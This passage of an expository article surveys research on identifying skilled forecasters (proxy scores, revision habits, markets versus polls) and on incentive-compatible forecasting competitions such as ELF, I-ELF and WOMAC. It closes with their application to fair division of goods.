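Liu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between surrogate scores and true accuracy in nine of the same 14 datasets, more datasets than for proxy scores or the other methods they tried. In the 2019 study, selection by surrogate score had lowered the error on the troublesome MIT questions to 0.359. But the method needs a lot of data. When Liu and colleagues kept only four or five forecasts per question, proxy scores produced very strong correlations on more datasets than surrogate scores did.

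Another weakness of tournament data is that people choose which questions to answer and when. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) avoided this in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* by asking everyone the same questions at the same times, in five rounds three weeks apart. Among the 175 people who completed all the rounds, a close relative of the proxy score correlated at 0.66 with actual accuracy. It was mainly useful for screening out people who make large errors. A few forecasters chosen this way were about as accurate as a much larger random group, but they didn't beat the full crowd, whereas selected forecasters did in many of Wang and colleagues' datasets. Himmelstein and colleagues had only a dozen questions, so their scores were based on less data.

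In the journal article that followed, *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (2023), the same researchers also asked forecasters to predict what others would say. They describe this as an incentive-compatible way to identify skill. A forecaster who disagrees with the crowd can report both her own belief and what she expects the crowd to say, so she has no need to present one as the other.

### Small, frequent revisions

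Proxy scores are one way to spot good forecasters early. Another is to look at how they change their minds. *Small steps to accuracy*, which Witkowski wrote with Atanasov, Ungar and the Penn psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, covers 481 questions from all four seasons of the tournament. The main sample is 515 forecasters who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. (It is a different group from the 515 in the proxy study.)

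The researchers measured how often people revised their forecasts, how large the revisions were, and how often people re-entered the same number. For example, someone who forecasts 25%, confirms it, then changes it to 45% and later to 9% has made two revisions averaging 28 percentage points. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, including the first, with revisions averaging 20 points. Superforecasters made five, with revisions averaging 11 points.

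To avoid judging people on the questions used to describe them, Atanasov and colleagues measured revision habits on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. They then split forecasters at the median step size and the median frequency. The average errors, again on the 0-to-2 scale, were:

| | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent revisions | 0.292 | 0.374 |
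| Infrequent revisions | 0.394 | 0.432 |

People who often re-entered an unchanged forecast were slightly less accurate than others who revised in similar ways.

These are correlations, and the two habits seem to reflect different strengths. People who revised in small steps were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. They also scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning. People who made frequent revisions started out no more accurate than others but improved more as a question went on. They logged in more, followed more news links and knew more about politics.

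Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each step shortened by up to 30%, and the error rose by up to 4%. Lengthening the steps by 20–30% reduced it by 0.3%. Most forecasters, including those who took small steps, were slightly too cautious, so it would be a mistake to tell them to take smaller steps. Small steps are still a sign of skill, but a weaker one than a track record. Step size on one half of the questions correlated at 0.45 with error on the other half, while error on the first half correlated at 0.75.

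The project randomly assigned about half of its participants to an hour of training in using base rates, combining sources and updating on news. The training improved accuracy by 8–10% in each season. In the study's sample, trained forecasters made revisions that were 12% smaller and 15% more frequent, though the difference in frequency was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the benefit of training to smaller steps, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 55%. This estimate is less certain than the effect of training, because the project randomized the training but not the step size. If training mainly improved people's first forecasts, their steps would shrink too, and the analysis could wrongly attribute some of the gain from better first forecasts to the smaller steps. The sample also includes only people who revised on at least ten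 questions, and training may have affected who met that threshold.

The findings may not apply to fields where a single event can rightly change a forecast by a large amount. Atanasov and colleagues mention sports and clinical drug trials as examples.

### Markets, polls and elite forecasters

The project's researchers also had to choose between asking people for probabilities and letting them trade. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as the crowd's forecast. Atanasov and other project members, without Witkowski, had compared the two methods in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), randomly assigning more than 2,400 participants to markets or polls. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts, but the polls were more accurate once the researchers weighted forecasters by past accuracy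 and applied other statistical adjustments.

Witkowski joined Atanasov, Mellers and Tetlock for the follow-up, *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which appeared at a conference in 2022 and in a journal in 2025. It covers 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, according to the economist Robin Hanson's summary, *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, on Overcoming Bias. The study included a type of market Hanson had invented, in which an automated trader always quotes a price, so participants don't have to find someone to trade with. This market did better than an ordinary exchange, mainly when there were few traders, and about as well as the best method of combining poll forecasts. Extremizing improved market prices too.

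The choice of people mattered more. When the researchers took the most accurate 2% of participants from one year and used only their forecasts in later years, accuracy was about 14–18% better. It made no difference whether a market or a poll had identified them. Atanasov, Witkowski and their coauthors therefore advise managers to employ "smaller, elite crowds".

The researchers chose the elite forecasters for their past accuracy rather than at random. The result is good evidence that past accuracy predicts future accuracy, but weaker evidence about why the elite did better, because the tournament also put its top forecasters in teams with one another. Participants in teams did better than those working alone, and the tournament experimentally assigned ordinary forecasters to teams. Hanson doesn't report how participants were divided between markets and polls in this study, so we can't assume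 they were randomly assigned as in the 2017 experiment.

Hanson accepts the advice for a private manager who can run a long contest and trusts whoever picks the winners. He worries more about public markets that would guide law or policy, where insiders could gain control over who counts as elite. For those markets, he recommends letting as many people as possible trade.

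## Can a contest with one prize reward honest forecasts?

The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters won free travel to a conference along with their title. People who want such a prize care about their rank rather than their score, so a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that honest forecasts give them the best chance of winning. Witkowski worked on this problem with Rupert Freeman, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, David Pennock and Krause. They presented a solution at the AAAI conference in 2018 and published the full version, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, in Management Science in 2023.

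Witkowski and his coauthors saw that a single large prize can attract more attention than small payments to every entrant, as when Netflix offered $1 million for the best prediction of its users' film ratings. Paying one winner is also cheaper to administer.

### Why the highest score rewards exaggeration

Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has probability 0.8, another thinks it has probability 0.9, and the higher quadratic score wins. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't occur, which she thinks has probability 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever the event occurs, so her chance rises to 0.8.

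A forecaster can gain more from a slight misreport than from exaggerating. Suppose three people predict a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest wins. If all of them say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them says 0.49 instead, that person wins whenever the number is below 0.495, which is almost half the time.

Real contestants do this kind of calculation. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data science platform, for forecasting the US college basketball tournament. He said afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. The organizer of such a contest may get forecasts that differ from what the entrants believe, and the entrants spend effort predicting one another.

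Changing how the scores determine the winner can't fully solve this. Witkowski and his coauthors proved that no deterministic contest, where the forecasts and outcomes alone settle who wins, is strictly incentive compatible. With one event and fixed rival forecasts, a report can win always, never, only if the event occurs, or only if it doesn't. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must share one of these four patterns. Someone who believes one of those probabilities does just as well by reporting another with the same pattern. More events allow more patterns, but the number is always finite.

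### A lottery with the right odds

The organizer therefore has to pick the winner by lottery, with better odds for better forecasts. Making each person's chance proportional to her score doesn't ensure honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.5 and her only rival reports 1. If the event doesn't occur, the rival scores zero and she wins with almost any report, so she can choose her report to score well if it does. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5 raises her chance of winning from 71% to 74%.

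The Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF) adds and subtracts instead. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + 1/n × (her score − the average score of the others).

The scores must lie between 0 and 1, so no forecaster's chance of winning is negative, and the chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't influence the others' average score, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score. With a proper scoring rule, she does that by reporting what she believes. Subtracting the others' average score comes from a payment rule that Kilgour and Gerchak published in 2004.

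For the forecaster who believes 0.8 and faces a rival reporting 0.9, the quadratic rule gives these chances:

| Her report | If the event occurs | If it doesn't | Expected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.485 | 0.585 | 0.505 |
| 0.95 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.494 |

Exaggerating now lowers her chance of winning by about 0.011, half the squared difference between 0.95 and 0.8. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because everyone prefers a higher chance of winning the only prize.

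ELF also rewards honest forecasts when a forecaster thinks her rivals know something she doesn't. Some earlier mechanisms don't, because the weight they give her score depends on her rivals' forecasts. In one example, a relatively well-informed forecaster competes with three others and believes the event has a probability of 0.8. Her rivals' forecasts tend to be higher when the event occurs, which gives her score more weight in that case, so she does best by reporting 0.843.

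### How much accuracy the lottery costs

Under ELF, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of entrants, because a forecaster's own score is at most 1 and the others' average is at least 0. In a contest with 100 entrants, a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. When there are several events, ELF in effect picks one at random and holds the lottery on that event. This rewards honest forecasts even if the events are related, but the 2/n limit applies no matter how many events there are.

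Even with only two forecasters, the lottery is only slightly better than a coin toss at picking the more accurate one. If the true probability is 0.8, a forecaster who says 0.8 beats one who says 0.9 just 50.5% of the time. Another theorem in the paper covers contests with two forecasters and one event that treat the forecasters alike, respond smoothly to their reports and always favor the more accurate one. Among these, no strictly incentive compatible contest ever gives the more accurate forecaster a better chance than ELF does.

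Which of two forecasts is more accurate depends on the scoring rule. If the true probability is 0.7, the quadratic rule ranks a forecast of 0.51 above one of 0.9, while the spherical rule, also common, does the reverse. An organizer can use either, but not the logarithmic rule, under which a forecaster can lose an unlimited number of points for a confident mistake. Witkowski and his coauthors proved that no smooth, strictly incentive-compatible contest that treats forecasters alike can always favor the person who is more accurate by the logarithmic rule.

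### One lottery per event

Their second mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate ELF lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A more accurate forecaster has better average odds, and luck evens out over many independent events, so the probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows. The events must be independent because a hundred copies of the same event test skill no better than one.

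I-ELF also assumes that forecasters believe the events are unrelated. A forecaster wants to win the lotteries that decide the contest, and if events are related, a lottery's chance of deciding it can depend on the event's outcome. Suppose she gives a candidate a 50% chance in one state, but thinks that winning this state's lottery is twice as likely to decide the contest if the candidate wins there. She then does best by reporting 67%, because her score matters twice as much to her if the candidate wins.

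Belief independence rules this out. It requires that learning the outcome of one event, or other people's forecasts of it, wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the other events. State results in a presidential election violate this assumption, since a surprise in one state suggests surprises in others.

I-ELF can also rank forecasters by the number of lotteries they win. Forecasters can submit some forecasts after other events have resolved, as long as the organizer draws no lottery until all forecasts are in.

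Earlier research had advised organizers to encourage cooperation to reduce the distortions of a contest. Witkowski and his coauthors concluded that an organizer can keep the competition and still get honest forecasts. But I-ELF may need many events to find the best forecaster. If every event had a true probability of 0.8, a forecaster who always says 0.8 would need about 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of beating one who always says 0.9. If both reported honestly and the higher total score won, about 170 events would be enough.

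### Fewer events for slightly less honesty

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, studied how this number grows with the number of contestants. (They refer to I-ELF simply as ELF.) They measured a forecaster's accuracy by the average squared distance between her beliefs and the true probabilities, and asked how many events guarantee a winner close to the best. Their formulas give the following numbers for a winner within 0.1 of the best with 95% probability:

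| Contest | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| I-ELF, original proof | 17.6 million | 2.3 billion |
| I-ELF, 2021 proof | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative Weights | 166,000 | 212,000 |
| Highest score, if everyone were honest | 1,520 | 1,980 |

These numbers of events are enough, but a real contest might need far fewer. However, Frongillo and colleagues also proved that the number I-ELF needs grows at least in proportion to n log n. For example, if one forecaster is perfect and 99 others are always completely wrong, the perfect one wins each lottery with probability 2%, and each of the others wins with probability just under 1%. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster expects two wins, but the luckiest of the others probably has at least four. The same limit applies to any similar truthful contest that awards one point per event.

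Multiplicative Weights, a standard machine learning algorithm, needs a number of events that grows only with log n. It holds one lottery at the end, in which a forecaster's chance is proportional to

exp(η × her total score),

where η is a small number chosen by the organizer. The table assumes η = 0.0025, so a lead of 400 points multiplies a forecaster's odds by about 2.7. A single forecast changes her total by at most one point and hardly affects her odds. Within that small range, her chance of winning rises almost in proportion to her score, so her best report is close to her belief. With this η, any report more than 0.01 away from her belief is worse than some other report, whatever her rivals do.

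If the organizer accepts errors of one percentage point, a contest with many entrants needs far fewer events. But entrants may still waste time modelling one another to gain a tiny advantage. A smaller η reduces this temptation but requires more events. Frongillo and colleagues left open whether an exactly truthful contest could work with as few events.

Landgraf's contest was much smaller than any of these guarantees require. Frongillo and colleagues count 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events, one for each possible pairing of the 68 teams. But a knockout tournament of that size has only 67 games, so most of those forecasts could never be checked.

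### Does the usual contest become honest with enough events?

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the incentive to lie doesn't always disappear in long contests, although many people had assumed it did, so organizers can't always ignore it. In their counterexample, the best forecaster gains by moving her forecasts toward those of her weaker rivals.

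Suppose a forecaster knows that each event has a probability of 0.9, while her rivals know nothing and always say 0.5. If she reports 0.9, she wins as long as fewer than 30% of the events fail to occur. If she reports 0.7, she wins as long as fewer than 40% fail to occur. With eight events, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.9 lowers her expected score but raises her chance of winning from 96.2% to 99.5%.

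Monroe and colleagues proved that a forecaster can gain from hedging however many events there are, so honest reporting by everyone is not an equilibrium in this setting. But the gain soon becomes very small as the number of events grows. With 32 events, the forecaster already wins more than 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly. Hedging is still a concern for an organizer who wants accurate probabilities, because a forecaster may report 0.7 when she believes 0.9 even if she gains almost nothing by it. It matters less if the organizer only wants to find the best forecaster.

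They also found that two contestants in the usual contest will report approximately what they believe if both think they could win and are uncertain enough about each other's forecasts. These conditions are more likely to hold with a moderate number of events, because in a very long contest the weaker forecaster has little hope of winning. The result does not cover contests with more than two contestants.

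### A contest without a lottery

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *WOMAC* that they knew of no significant competition that had used ELF or the method of Frongillo and colleagues. They think one important reason is the randomness, since organizers want the same forecasts and outcomes always to produce the same winner. It is also hard to persuade strong forecasters to accept a lottery. In one contest they analyzed, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023, 1,683 entrants answered every question. ELF would have given even a perfect forecaster among them at most a 0.12% chance of winning.

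Their alternative, WOMAC, has no lottery. To score Anna's forecast on one question, the organizer finds the rivals who were most accurate against real outcomes, averages their forecasts on that question, and measures Anna's distance from the average. Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.05 occurs, and the best rivals' forecasts averaged 0.04. A forecaster who said 0.06 has a squared error of 0.88 against the outcome, but only 0.0004 against the rivals' average. The method resembles Witkowski's proxy scores, except that outcomes determine whose forecasts go into the proxy.

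Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on the Astral Codex Ten contest and on data from a later IARPA competition. They scored forecasters on 5 to 40 questions and compared the scores with the same people's errors on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted those errors better than ordinary scores did. This is good evidence that WOMAC needs fewer questions to identify skill. But the forecasters weren't competing under WOMAC's rules, so the tests don't show whether they would have forecast honestly under them.

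Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about forecasters' errors, honesty is an equilibrium if the organizer scores forecasts against the true probabilities. They didn't prove this for WOMAC, which has to estimate those probabilities. Because WOMAC is deterministic, the theorem of Witkowski and his coauthors implies that it can't be strictly incentive compatible with yes-or-no events. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that forecasters are unlikely to end up guessing one another's answers, because the reference group has to be accurate. But a forecaster who expects the reference group to disagree with her can still gain by moving toward its answer, as with proxy scores.

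### From forecasts to fair shares

ELF divides a fixed quantity, the chance of winning, according to what people report, and the same formula can divide goods. Freeman, Witkowski, Pennock and Vaughan used this connection in *An Equivalence Between Fair Division and Wagering Mechanisms* (2024) to find new ways of sharing things without money. The idea dates from a 2019 conference paper by Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan, *An Equivalence Between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms*.

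In a wagering mechanism, forecasters put money into a pot, and the organizer redistributes it according to their accuracy. Freeman explains in *Wagering Mechanisms* that someone who will receive $15 if an event occurs and $23 if it doesn't in effect holds 15 "yes" tickets and 23 "no" tickets. Each ticket pays $1 if it is right, so she values it at her probability of that outcome. The organizer has therefore divided two goods among people who value them differently. Conversely, if someone's values for a set of goods add up to 1, the organizer can treat those values as probabilities and use a wagering mechanism to divide the goods.

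Suppose two charities share a stock of canned and fresh food. The first attributes 80% of the stock's value to the canned food and 20% to the fresh, while the second attributes 90% and 10%. Treating these as forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9, ELF's formula gives the following division:

| | Share of canned food | Share of fresh food | Value to that charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First charity | 48.5% | 58.5% | 0.505 |
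| Second charity | 51.5% | 41.5% | 0.505 |

Each charity gets more than half of the total value by its own estimate, so neither would prefer the other's share. A charity gains nothing by lying. For example, if the first charity claimed to value canned food at 95%, it would receive a share worth only 0.494 to it.

Freeman and colleagues present this as the first incentive-compatible way to divide goods that is fair in both these senses and responds to people's preferences. They also proved that, for two people and under mild technical conditions, formulas of this type are the only incentive-compatible ones that distribute everything.

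The division is honest and fair but inefficient. If the first charity exchanged 7% of the canned food for the rest of the fresh food, it would value its share at 0.532, and the second charity would value its own at 0.527. The formula leaves such gains unused because it responds only weakly to differences in preferences, just as ELF only slightly favors the better forecaster.

*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) reviews the 2024 paper in an appendix and applies a rule of the same form to indivisible goods, which can't be split into percentages as food can. Each of n people nominates her n − 1 favorite goods. ELF's formula then gives her chance of getting each good, using a score of 1 if she nominated it and 0 if she didn't.

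A lottery with these odds could still leave someone with almost nothing. Ma and colleagues therefore coordinate the draws so that everyone always gets at least one sixth of her "maximin share", the most she could guarantee herself by dividing the goods into one bundle per person and receiving the bundle she values least. Previous truthful methods for any number of people guaranteed only a fraction of this share that shrinks as more people take part.
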